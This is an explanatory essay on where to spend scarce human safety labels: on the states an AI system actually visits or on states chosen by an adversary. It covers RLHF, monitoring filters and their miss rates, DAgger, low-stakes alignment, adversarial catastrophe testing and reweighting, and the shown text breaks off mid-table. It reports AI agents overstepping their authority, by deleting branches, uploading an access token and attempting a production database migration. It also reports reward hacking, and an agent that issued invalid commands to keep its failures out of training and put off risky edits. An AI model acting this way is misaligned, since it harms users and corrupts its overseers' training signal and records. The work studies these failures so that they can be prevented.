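# Where to spend scarce human safety labels: states an AI system visits or states chosen to make it fail

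## What a safety label is and how a failure gets missed

A safety label is one human judgement of something an AI system did, or proposes to do, in a particular situation. It may be a verdict of safe or unsafe, a score, or a choice of the better of two replies. Developers use safety labels to train AI systems, to build filters that monitor them and to estimate how often they fail. Good labels take time and often expertise, and a system in wide use acts far more often than people can check, so someone has to choose which situations to label. They can choose situations that arise in the system's ordinary use, or ones picked or built because the system will probably fail there. Researchers disagree about the right mix, partly because they want labels for different purposes and define a missed failure differently.

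Suppose a company's engineers use a coding assistant every day, and a team of four people reviews some of its work. The assistant reads files, writes code and runs commands on the company's machines. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with such assistants, points out that reviewers have to judge both the code and the actions the assistant took while producing it, since those actions may have effects that never appear in the code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes real cases from Anthropic's incident log. Anthropic's assistant deleted remote branches (shared copies of work in progress) after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted a migration (a change of structure) on a production database, which live services depend on.

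The state is the situation in which the system acts. For the assistant, it consists of the user's request, the conversation so far, and the files and command results it can see. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state, here a trained neural network. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) write a policy as a function σ: S → Δ(A), which assigns to every state in the set S a probability distribution over the possible actions A. The assistant may therefore run a harmless command and a destructive one in the same state on different occasions, so judging one action safe does not show that later actions in that state will be safe. The policy also influences which states come next. An assistant that responds to a login error by searching for other people's credentials will reach states that a more cautious assistant never enters. A visited state is one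 that the current policy meets in training or use.

### Three uses for the same label

The team can use its labels for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements replace a hand-written formula for success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mostly covers methods that work in two stages. Developers first use the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores behaviour. They then train the policy to earn high scores, including in states that no person has labelled. A few thousand labels can affect millions of actions this way, and the reward model's mistakes can spread just as widely. If reviewers tend to favour changes that pass every test, the assistant may learn to delete the tests that fail. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score through behaviour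 that the people who set the score did not want.

Labels can also train or check a filter, a separate program that inspects each action before it runs. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a language model as a filter to block actions beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, and only 52 real cases in which the assistant had overstepped. The real set is small because each case requires the assistant to try something dangerous in a live session and a person to notice and record it. The filter blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions, but let through 5.7% of the synthetic attempts and 17% of the real ones. With only 52 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so it is much less precise than the figure for synthetic attempts. The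 two sets also contain different sorts of action, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the synthetic cases being easier.

The failure rate is the share of states occurring in use in which the system fails. To estimate it directly, the team needs a random sample of the assistant's work. Labels on especially difficult cases can't be used for this unless the team can correct for how it chose them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes tests on conversations chosen because they were highly likely to draw out a bad response, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Those conversations may still be excellent material for training.

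### What it means to miss more failures

Some failures matter more than others, and a sum over states expresses this:

Expected harm = Σₛ (how often state s occurs) × (chance of failure in s) × (cost of that failure)

If the first factor is a share of all actions, the sum gives the average harm per action. The factors can change separately. A new group of users causes a distribution shift, a change in how often each state occurs, even if the assistant stays the same. An update to the model changes the chance of failure, and usually the mix of states too. Giving the assistant access to the production database makes mistakes that used to be trivial more harmful.

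Cost is itself a matter of judgement. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company graded sessions from 0 to 10 for severity. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Such a scale puts failures in order, but a 10 may be thousands of times worse than a 7, so the formula needs something like money or hours of repair. Suppose the team's assistant fails in four ways, with these rates and costs:

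| Failure | Times per million actions | Hours of repair each | Total hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overwrites a scratch file | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Deletes a remote branch | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Uploads an access token | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Damages the production database | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

If the team's labels reveal only the overwritten scratch files, the team misses three kinds of failure, which account for 80 occurrences and 22,000 hours of harm. If the labels reveal only the deleted branches and the uploaded tokens, it misses two kinds, with 1,010 occurrences and 21,000 hours. If they reveal only the database failure, it misses three kinds, with 1,070 occurrences and 3,000 hours. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore disagree about which labelling plan misses least. Finding the branches and tokens is best if they count distinct failures, finding the scratch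 files is best if they count occurrences, and finding the database failure is best if they count hours of harm.

AI systems can fail in many different ways. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, studied 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge looked for concrete failures in the 1,033 sessions with low success scores, and the researchers grouped its descriptions into 538 categories, an average of fewer than two sessions per category. Their method puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and the developer stops testing once that limit is low enough. Bringing it below 10%, a generous threshold, took 3,045 labelled sessions on average. The measure combines novelty with frequency, so a hundred undiscovered kinds of failure hardly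 affect it if together they are very rare. It ignores severity, so an unseen way of destroying the database counts the same as an equally rare way of losing a scratch file.

### What a clean random sample proves

The database failure in the table happens once in 100,000 actions. Say the team labels 10,000 actions at random, a large effort for four people, and recognises every failure it looks at. The chance that one random action is free of the database failure is 0.99999, and the chance that all of them are is

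0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

The team therefore has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure that causes most of the harm, even though the assistant will damage the database about ten times over a million actions.

If the team finds no failures of any kind in its sample of 10,000, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. The standard method takes as its limit the largest failure rate U that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. Solving (1 − U)^10,000 = 0.05 gives U ≈ 0.0003. This limit is thirty times the rate of the database failure and would allow 300 failures in a million actions. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by setting the upper limit after n clean trials at about 3/n.

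The same equation gives the number of clean labels a claim requires. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) puts it at about 2,995 for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. For a rate below 1 in 100,000, it is nearly 300,000. At five minutes a label, that is 25,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for the team of four, and the company will have replaced the assistant several times by then. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which deals with when an operator should let an agent act without approval, calculates that ten clean approvals are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. It also warns against treating a limit on the failure rate per action as a limit on the chance of failure over a whole period of use. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure.

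Chat systems have the same problem. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message, and the system might well answer it properly.

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise a failure when they see it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. These testers were not working on their own projects and did not know what the study was measuring, so a dedicated review team should do better. But if the team of four caught database failures at the testers' rate, its chance of flagging at least one failure in 10,000 random labels would fall from about 10% to little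 more than 1%. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, recorded 23 instances in which participants ran only generic checks, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its solution. Such checks would not necessarily expose the hidden defects in the study's tasks.

### Why human labels are still scarce

One response is to hand the labelling to AI models, and in 2026 they do much of it. In Anthropic's experiment the filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found that a thorough human review of a single transcript could require extensive research, so two AI annotators worked through 10,000 transcripts under human supervision. AI models also produce training labels. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document that sets out how its models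 should behave, says that the model Claude itself uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

People still write the standard that the AI graders apply. For its work on mental health, OpenAI wrote guides describing good and bad responses to people in distress, and had outside clinicians and safety experts review its definitions. Automated graders then scored the models against those guides on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately rated more than 1,800 responses, and agreed with each other about whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. An automated grader's scores cannot be much more certain than the human judgements that define its task.

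Someone has to settle those disagreements and check the graders. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for both, developed at the evaluation company Forum AI. Senior experts help define the standard, and other experts apply it to a reference set of responses. When those experts disagree, a senior expert decides, and the deepest disagreements go to a larger group. Engineers then adjust the AI judge until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) similarly counts an AI judge's scores only if its agreement with human reviewers reaches a set threshold.

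Checking an AI labeller's work takes fewer human labels than grading everything by hand, but still many. When Li and colleagues audited a cheap AI labeller with trusted labels, they needed 896 trusted labels on average, down from 3,045. In exchange, they had to evaluate an average of 8,943 sessions before they could stop, drawn with repeats from 4,961 recorded sessions. A large AI model supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment measured the reduction in labels but not how well people would do as auditors.

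When failures are rare, a filter also raises many false alarms for each real one. A filter with the error rates that Anthropic reported, run on a million of the assistant's actions, would catch about eight of the ten database failures and wrongly flag around 4,000 harmless actions. If the team wants to learn from the alarms, a person has to check them, and checking them properly is slow. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on supervising advanced AI, argues that people could often understand any particular action if they investigated it for long enough, and that the practical limit is how much human time a project can spend on each action. In the discussion below the essay, one reader gives the example of an assistant that submits a change to a company's code. To judge the change, the reviewer needs to understand the relevant code, the tests that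 the assistant added and what the change was meant to do.

The team of four may therefore have a few thousand careful labels to use each year. There are three main positions on where to use them. The first is that people should label visited states, because the failures users meet today happen there and the labels correct the system as it now behaves. The second is that people should label adversarially chosen states, which someone picks or builds expecting the system to fail, because attackers, changed conditions or a later version of the system may reach dangerous states that today's use almost never produces. The third is that people should label whichever states would be most informative, wherever they come from, especially those where the label would change what the policy does.

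## The case for labelling the states the current policy visits

The argument for visited states has four steps:

1. An AI system can only do harm in states that it reaches.
2. A changed policy reaches different states, so labels from an earlier version cover the new version's behaviour less well.
3. If people label the states the current policy visits, and developers quickly retrain on those labels, they correct new errors soon after the errors appear.
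4. So nobody has to guess which states a later version will reach.

Suppose an update leads the team's coding assistant to start rewriting slow database queries. The previous version never tried this, so none of the team's old labels cover it. The team could have tried to foresee the change and label invented examples, but it would also have labelled examples of many changes that never came. Under the plan above, the team waits for the first real sessions, labels some of them and retrains. How far RLHF policies move in practice from the states their old labels cover is an empirical question. The theory of imitation learning explains why this movement can do so much damage.

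### How copying an expert goes wrong

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as an expert would. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records an expert doing the task and trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Every label therefore comes from a state the expert reached. When the policy makes a mistake, it may enter a state the expert never reached, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

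*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how fast these errors can build up. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and ε the policy's chance of a wrong action at each step in states the expert visits. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect.

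For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows for failure at every step. The actual number depends on how mistakes spread. If one mistake ruins everything after it, step t goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to about 37 failures over 100 steps. Ross and colleagues also cite a formula from a sequence-prediction problem, which fits a task where a second mistake cancels the first and gives about 29. If each mistake affects only its own step, the expected number is 1.

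| Steps in the task | Each mistake affects one step | A second mistake cancels the first | One mistake ruins the rest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 901 |

Lengthening a task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of failed steps by ten when mistakes stay isolated, and by about seventy when they are permanent. With permanent mistakes, the growth slows beyond 100 steps because a policy can't fail at more steps than the task contains.

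### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its basic form it works like this:

1. An expert performs the task. Developers record each state with the expert's action and train a first policy on the records.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, and developers record the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action that he or she would have taken there.
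4. Developers add the new labels to all the old ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for many rounds and keep the policy that performs best in a validation test.

The expert can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, since a weak policy acting alone may reach states that a better one never would. A DAgger label gives the right action, so it contains more information than a verdict of "unsafe".

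A policy trained this way is guaranteed a total cost at most about uTε above the expert's, where ε is the error rate in the policy's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The argument for this bound starts with the expert performing all T steps, then hands them over to the policy one at a time. Each handover adds at most u, and only when the policy disagrees with the expert, so it adds at most uε on average. The T handovers together therefore add at most uTε.

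With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the limit is 1 if a mistake loses one step and 5 if it loses five. If a mistake can ruin the entire task, u is 100 and the limit is 100, the same as for behaviour cloning. The limit therefore grows linearly with T only if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps.

The two formulas also use different error rates, and a 1% error rate may be much harder to reach in the policy's own states, which include those its mistakes have led to. Some policy of the kind being trained must be able to imitate the expert well across the whole collection of states. Training must also be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the expert is needed again in each one.

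Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, using a human driver as the expert and about 1,000 labelled images per round. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the driver's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one. DAgger policies reached those states, received labels for them and learned to get out. The kart game was a favourable test, however, because it put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, so no mistake could do lasting damage.

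### Whether the expert's states would do after all

Newer theory gives behaviour cloning better guarantees. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the number of demonstrations required for a given level of performance can grow with T instead of T². The result requires training with logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. It also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and that the model can represent the expert exactly. Under these conditions, labelling the policy's own states has no general advantage over behaviour cloning for the same number of complete runs.

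The last of those assumptions matters a good deal. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) shows that when no available model can match the expert, a trained model's error can be a multiple of the best available model's error. For any objective in the style of next-token prediction, that multiple grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

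Foster and colleagues also count complete runs, whereas a safety team pays for each state it examines. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states. Their algorithm runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert about that state alone and updates the policy. It has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning when

C is well below R/μ.

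C is the price of a label on a visited state divided by the price of a state from an expert demonstration. R is the most a whole task can be worth, and μ is the loss from one wrong action if the expert then takes over, the same idea as u. If a task is worth 100 and a mistake loses 2, a visited-state label can be better value even at many times the price of a demonstrated state. If a mistake loses 50, the advantage disappears at about twice the price. In simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps, the algorithm matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

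Coding agents drift as Ross and colleagues describe. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared "student" models with the expert model they had learned to copy. The difference between their working histories shrank slightly over the first ten turns, rose steeply until about turn 30 and then kept growing. The researchers next let a student begin each task, switched to the expert at a random turn and trained the student on the expert's part. A model trained on 961 of these corrected runs and 961 ordinary demonstrations solved 39.0% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 36.0% for a model trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations. The larger student got much worse when it was trained on its own successful runs without corrections, so the new states were useful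 because an expert showed what to do in them.

Labelling the states a weak policy visits can still be a poor use of labels. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained a small coding agent with a larger model as its teacher. Their version of DAgger let the teacher take many of the turns at first and fewer later. The resulting agent solved 27.3% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 22.9% after training on the teacher's runs and 23.4% after training on only the student's runs. The student-only method was furthest behind early on, with 13% against 20% on a smaller test after 3,000 training samples. It lagged because the untrained student kept going wrong before it reached anything useful.

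There may also be good states that the current policy never visits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRD* that before training, student models differed from their teacher 1.5 to 2.4 times as much in states the teacher would reach as in their own. Training only on the students' states closed this gap slowly. Steering the students part of the way towards the teacher's choices raised their average scores on maths problems by 0.9 to 2.0 points. The team's assistant could have a similar gap. If it never asks before changing a database, its sessions contain no states in which someone has refused permission, so reviewers can't label how it responds to a refusal. Training on a DAgger label of "ask first" would eventually lead the assistant to such states, but training on a verdict of "unsafe" might not. All three of these experiments used AI models as experts, so labels were plentiful and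 the results don't show how many human labels each approach would need.

### The low-stakes argument

DAgger requires an expert who knows the right action. Paul Christiano's essay "Low-stakes alignment" (2021) makes a broader case about building "aligned" systems, which act as their developers intend. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. Only average behaviour then counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may behave badly until retraining corrects it, but by assumption this does little harm. Developers can therefore train on the decisions that arise, without anticipating difficult ones.

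Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use this argument in a plan for overseeing an AI research agent. They restate Christiano's formal goal, which is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

ρ × k × √T.

- ρ (rho) is the largest difference that any one decision can make, supposing that the system acts well ever after. It plays the same part as u in DAgger.
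- k is the latency, the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one.
- T is now the total number of decisions the system makes, over its whole period of use.

In online learning, where a system learns as it goes, this shortfall is called regret. The square root reflects how quickly the system improves. If its average error at decision t shrinks as 1/√t, the errors up to decision T add up to about 2√T. "Of the order of" means the formula leaves out constant factors like this 2.

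Suppose ρ is 1, k is 1,000 and T is 100 million. The square root of T is 10,000, so the limit on the total shortfall is about 1 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million, or 0.1 per decision, which is a tenth of the worst possible result. Cutting the latency to 100 decisions would lower this to 0.01 per decision. With the original latency, the system would have to make 10 billion decisions to reach 0.01. At that latency, the formula gives no information below a million decisions (k²), because its limit is higher than the most the system could lose.

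Latency can be very large in a popular product. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so k is about 25 to 33 million. By the formula, the limit would be uninformative for more than 4,000 years, but the formula is needlessly pessimistic about latency. If k separate learners take turns, each has its feedback before its next decision. Each makes T/k decisions, with regret of order ρ√(T/k), so their total regret is of order ρ√(kT). That limit falls to 0.1 per request after 100 training cycles, which take Cursor about a week.

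Both formulas rely on convex losses. A convex loss has no local minimum worse than the global one, so repeated small improvements lead towards the best solution. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and for them Christiano offers only an informal argument. He argues that training that fails to find the best possible network would hold back an aligned system as well, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. A good alignment method would in any case need an explanation of why an aligned network is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. Christiano thought the experiments available in 2021 broadly fitted this argument and was prepared to change his mind if later ones did not. The result is therefore plausible for neural networks but not guaranteed.

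The derivation also assumes that the training signal is perfect. Buhl and colleagues allow for a share of errors, ε′, remaining after training, which adds a term of order ρε′T. If 1% of decisions remain wrong in the example above, this term is at most 0.01 per decision, and that amount does not shrink however long the system keeps learning.

### What has to hold in practice

The case for labelling visited states assumes that retraining is fast, reviewers recognise failures, the system can't corrupt its own training, and no single decision is ruinous.

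Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies after this training. The training signal comes from users' reactions, which cost almost nothing to collect. But a team that produces 3,000 careful labels a year would have fewer than two for each five-hour cycle. It could wait for more labels or rely on cheaper signals that miss more.

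The case is weaker where it depends on reviewers recognising dangerous actions. If they missed as many dangerous commands as the testers in Anthropic's coding study, most dangerous actions would enter the training data as approved, and faster retraining would only teach the system the mistake sooner. These errors can do harm even when the stakes of each action are small. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand.

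Cursor's agent has already interfered with its own training in a mild way. Its developers used to discard training examples in which it issued an invalid tool command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues began counting the invalid commands as failures, and changed the reward after monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer edits. They could make these changes because the agent had no control over the monitoring. An agent that could alter its logs, or choose which sessions people reviewed, could hide its failures for much longer.

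Suppose that the team's assistant deletes the production database along with its only backups. A reviewer recognises the failure immediately, the developers retrain within the hour, and the assistant has no access to its logs or training data. The argument still fails, because a single decision was ruinous. The new label may prevent the next deletion, but it can't bring the data back, even if the team retrains after every decision. An expert who takes over at the next step can't recover the data either, so u is as large as the rest of the task, and ρ is whatever the data was worth to the company. The team can lower the stakes by keeping backups that the assistant can't reach, or by requiring a person to approve every deletion. If it can't do either, someone has to find the dangerous state before the assistant reaches it in use.

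## The case for labelling states chosen by an adversary

The case for adversarially chosen states is strongest for failures that are rare and can't be undone. Testers can provoke such a failure in a copy of the company's systems, where it does no harm. Reviewers label it, and developers train the assistant to act differently before it gets access to the real database. Today's sessions are a poor guide to where testers should look, because attackers search for a system's weak states and a retrained policy may drift into them.

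Attackers can find states where a system fails that ordinary use would not reveal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games, and the same exploit worked against two other strong Go programs.

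A policy that learns reward hacking also acts as an adversary to its own reward model. According to the FAR.AI essay, people can correct the reward model as training goes on, but the policy may exploit its errors faster than people can correct them.

### Labelling events that have not happened

Paul Christiano, whose low-stakes argument supports labelling visited states, had modelled the opposite situation five years earlier. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. In the model, a system acts over a series of episodes, and each episode leaves a transcript of what the system observed and did. Reviewers can judge any transcript, including an invented one, so labelling can start before anyone uses the system. Once the system is in use, it has no time to consult a reviewer, and a single catastrophe counts as complete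 failure.

Reviewers should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the system to handle them. Suppose an assistant deletes a database because of a message forged in a manager's name. The reviewer has to judge both whether the deletion was catastrophically bad and whether an assistant should be able to handle a forgery that convincing.

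With unlimited labels, developers could run the system in every possible environment, add each catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until no catastrophes remain. This process is certain to finish if the system can learn the task, but there are too many environments for it to be practical. If a session has 20 points at which the assistant's surroundings can respond in any of ten ways, there are 10²⁰ possible sessions.

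Christiano therefore replaces the full search with a game against an adversary, a second trained program that controls the system's surroundings:

1. The system and the adversary take turns to act, which produces a transcript.
2. If the reviewer finds a catastrophe, the transcript goes into the system's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with +1. The count of safe games returns to zero.
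3. If the reviewer finds none, the adversary gets −1 and the two play again.
4. After a set number of safe games in a row, the system may begin a real episode.

A long run of safe games proves only that this adversary could not find a catastrophe. Christiano hoped, but did not assume, that reality would be no better at finding one. He also wrote that the method has serious problems and probably can't work alone. One practical difficulty is the time needed for labelling. If the team requires 1,000 games before each real session and a reviewer takes five minutes to judge each game, the reviewing takes about 83 hours per session. A model that imitates the reviewers would therefore have to do most of the judging.

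### Average loss, worst loss and the set of allowed states

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which, like expected harm, counts each state in proportion to how often it occurs. As DeepMind (2019) explained in an article on robustness, testing on a held-out set of data measures this kind of average performance. A guarantee about the average also lapses when the states in use no longer match those in training, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out. Worst-case training minimises a different quantity:

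worst loss = the largest L(s) for any state s in the set S

Here L(s) is the policy's loss in state s. How often a state occurs doesn't matter, so a state that occurs once a century counts as much as one that occurs every minute. The result now depends on S, the set of states the adversary may choose from.

Suppose the team has to choose between two versions of its assistant. Version A runs every command immediately. Version B asks a person before each command that changes anything, and each request takes three minutes (0.05 hours) of that person's time.

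| State | Times per million actions | Hours lost each time, version A | Hours lost each time, version B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine change | 500,000 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Command that would destroy the production database | 10 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| The same command, with an attacker using the approver's account | 0 so far | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Over a million actions, version A loses 20,000 hours and version B about 25,000, so version A has the lower average loss. If S contains the first two states, version B has a far lower worst loss, at three minutes against 2,000 hours. If whoever drew up S thought only of routine changes, version A has the lower worst loss. If S includes the attacker, both versions have a worst loss of 2,000 hours and the objective rates them equally, although version B would still save the database ten times in every million actions.

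A reader of Christiano's essay raised the general form of this problem. If the environment can do anything and reviewers judge only by outcomes, some environments will produce a catastrophe whatever the system does, so no policy can pass. Either someone has to limit what the environment may do, or reviewers have to judge the system's decision instead of the outcome. Christiano's two conditions for a catastrophe do some of each, but reviewers must still decide largely for themselves what counts as "plausible".

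The adversary can also be limited mathematically. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017) lets the adversary alter the training data but applies a penalty that grows with the size of the change. This protects against states near those in the data, but it offers no such assurance about a forged message if the data contain nothing like one. The designer also still has to decide what "near" means.

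A pure worst-case objective is also more cautious than most people want. Christiano's objective is the highest reward a policy can earn without ever making a catastrophic decision. Under that rule, the team would prefer a third version of its assistant, which asks only before running commands that could destroy production data. This version would lose almost no time on routine changes and still protect the database from everyone except the attacker.

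### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

When a policy rarely fails, an adversary has few failures to learn from and struggles to find dangerous states. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by using records that developers already have from training. Earlier versions of the policy failed much more often, and if they failed in similar states to the final version, their failures show where to test it.

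The researchers tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car round a track and failed if the car hit a wall. The starting condition was the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body on its feet, starting from a given standing pose, and failed if the body's head dropped below 0.7 metres.

For each training episode, they recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise affected the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They discarded the records from the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often, and trained a failure predictor on the rest. The predictor is a neural network that estimates the chance of failure from a given starting condition. For the humanoid, it compared each new pose with the 32 most similar poses in the records.

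To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the ordinary distribution, picked the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and ran the final agent from there. If the agent survived, they drew a new batch. Drawing new batches limits the effect of the predictor's errors. With a perfect predictor, it would be quicker to test the single most dangerous state repeatedly, but a real predictor may be badly wrong about that state.

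They compared this with random testing and with replay, which retried the starting conditions under which the agent had failed in training, most recent first. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure. Each figure is the median for five separately trained agents, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Replay | Failure predictor | Speed-up over random testing |
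|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no gain | 5 (3–11) | 198 times (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The speed-ups are medians of the five agents' own ratios, so they differ slightly from what the other columns would give. The simulator recognised failures automatically, so Uesato and colleagues saved computing time rather than human labour. Once they included the time to train the predictor, the guided search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. If a person had needed five minutes to judge each humanoid episode, the random search would have taken about 9,000 hours of judging and the guided search less than three.

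Random testing could also have made agents look safer than they were. Training the humanoid took just under 300,000 episodes. Over the same number of random test episodes, the typical agent would still have had a more than 5% chance of showing no failures.

A weak agent's failures can help to find a strong agent's if the same states are difficult for both. Uesato and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the chance of failure is the difficulty of the state multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its records contain 1,000 times as many failures, and the predictor learns which states are difficult 1,000 times sooner. The predictor may estimate the final agent's weakness poorly, but the search needs only a ranking of states.

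The researchers also used the predictor to choose the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the random method's choice. Reliability did not improve steadily over training, so a developer who took the newest version could have ended up with a less reliable agent than an earlier one.

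In these experiments, Uesato and colleagues took all the starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, so the adversary could choose only tracks and poses that the agent could have met anyway. The results are therefore strong evidence for looking for hard cases within ordinary use, but little evidence about attacks from outside it.

### Recovering the failure rate from a skewed sample

A sample full of hard cases exaggerates the failure rate. Reweighting corrects this, provided that the team knows how it skewed the sample. Let p(x) be the probability that state x occurs in ordinary use, f(x) the chance that the system fails there, and q(x) the probability that the team picks x for labelling. The failure rate is

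Σₓ p(x) × f(x).

Suppose state x occurs in ordinary use with probability p(x), the team picks it for labelling with probability q(x), and the system fails there with probability f(x). To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the team counts each failure it finds as p(x)/q(x) failures, adds these up and divides by the number of labels. If it picked a state ten times as often as the state occurs, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. On average, state x contributes q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x) × f(x) to the estimate, which is its share of the true rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any q that is above zero wherever ordinary use could produce a failure.

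The choice of q does affect how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when

q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x).

To see why, square each failure's weight and take the average, which gives

Σₓ p(x)² × f(x) / q(x).

The variance is lowest when this sum is lowest. Increasing q(x) lowers state x's term at the rate p(x)² × f(x) / q(x)². At the best q, this rate is the same for every state, since otherwise the team could lower the sum by shifting probability from states with a lower rate to states with a higher one. Setting the rates equal and solving for q gives the rule.

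If the outcome in each state were certain, f would always be 0 or 1, and the rule would put every label on states where the system fails. When chance affects the outcome, the square root shifts some labels to safer states.

Suppose 99% of the assistant's sessions are routine and 1% involve the production database. Suppose also that the assistant fails in one routine session in a million and in one database session in a hundred.

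| | Routine sessions | Database sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| p, share of ordinary use | 0.99 | 0.01 |
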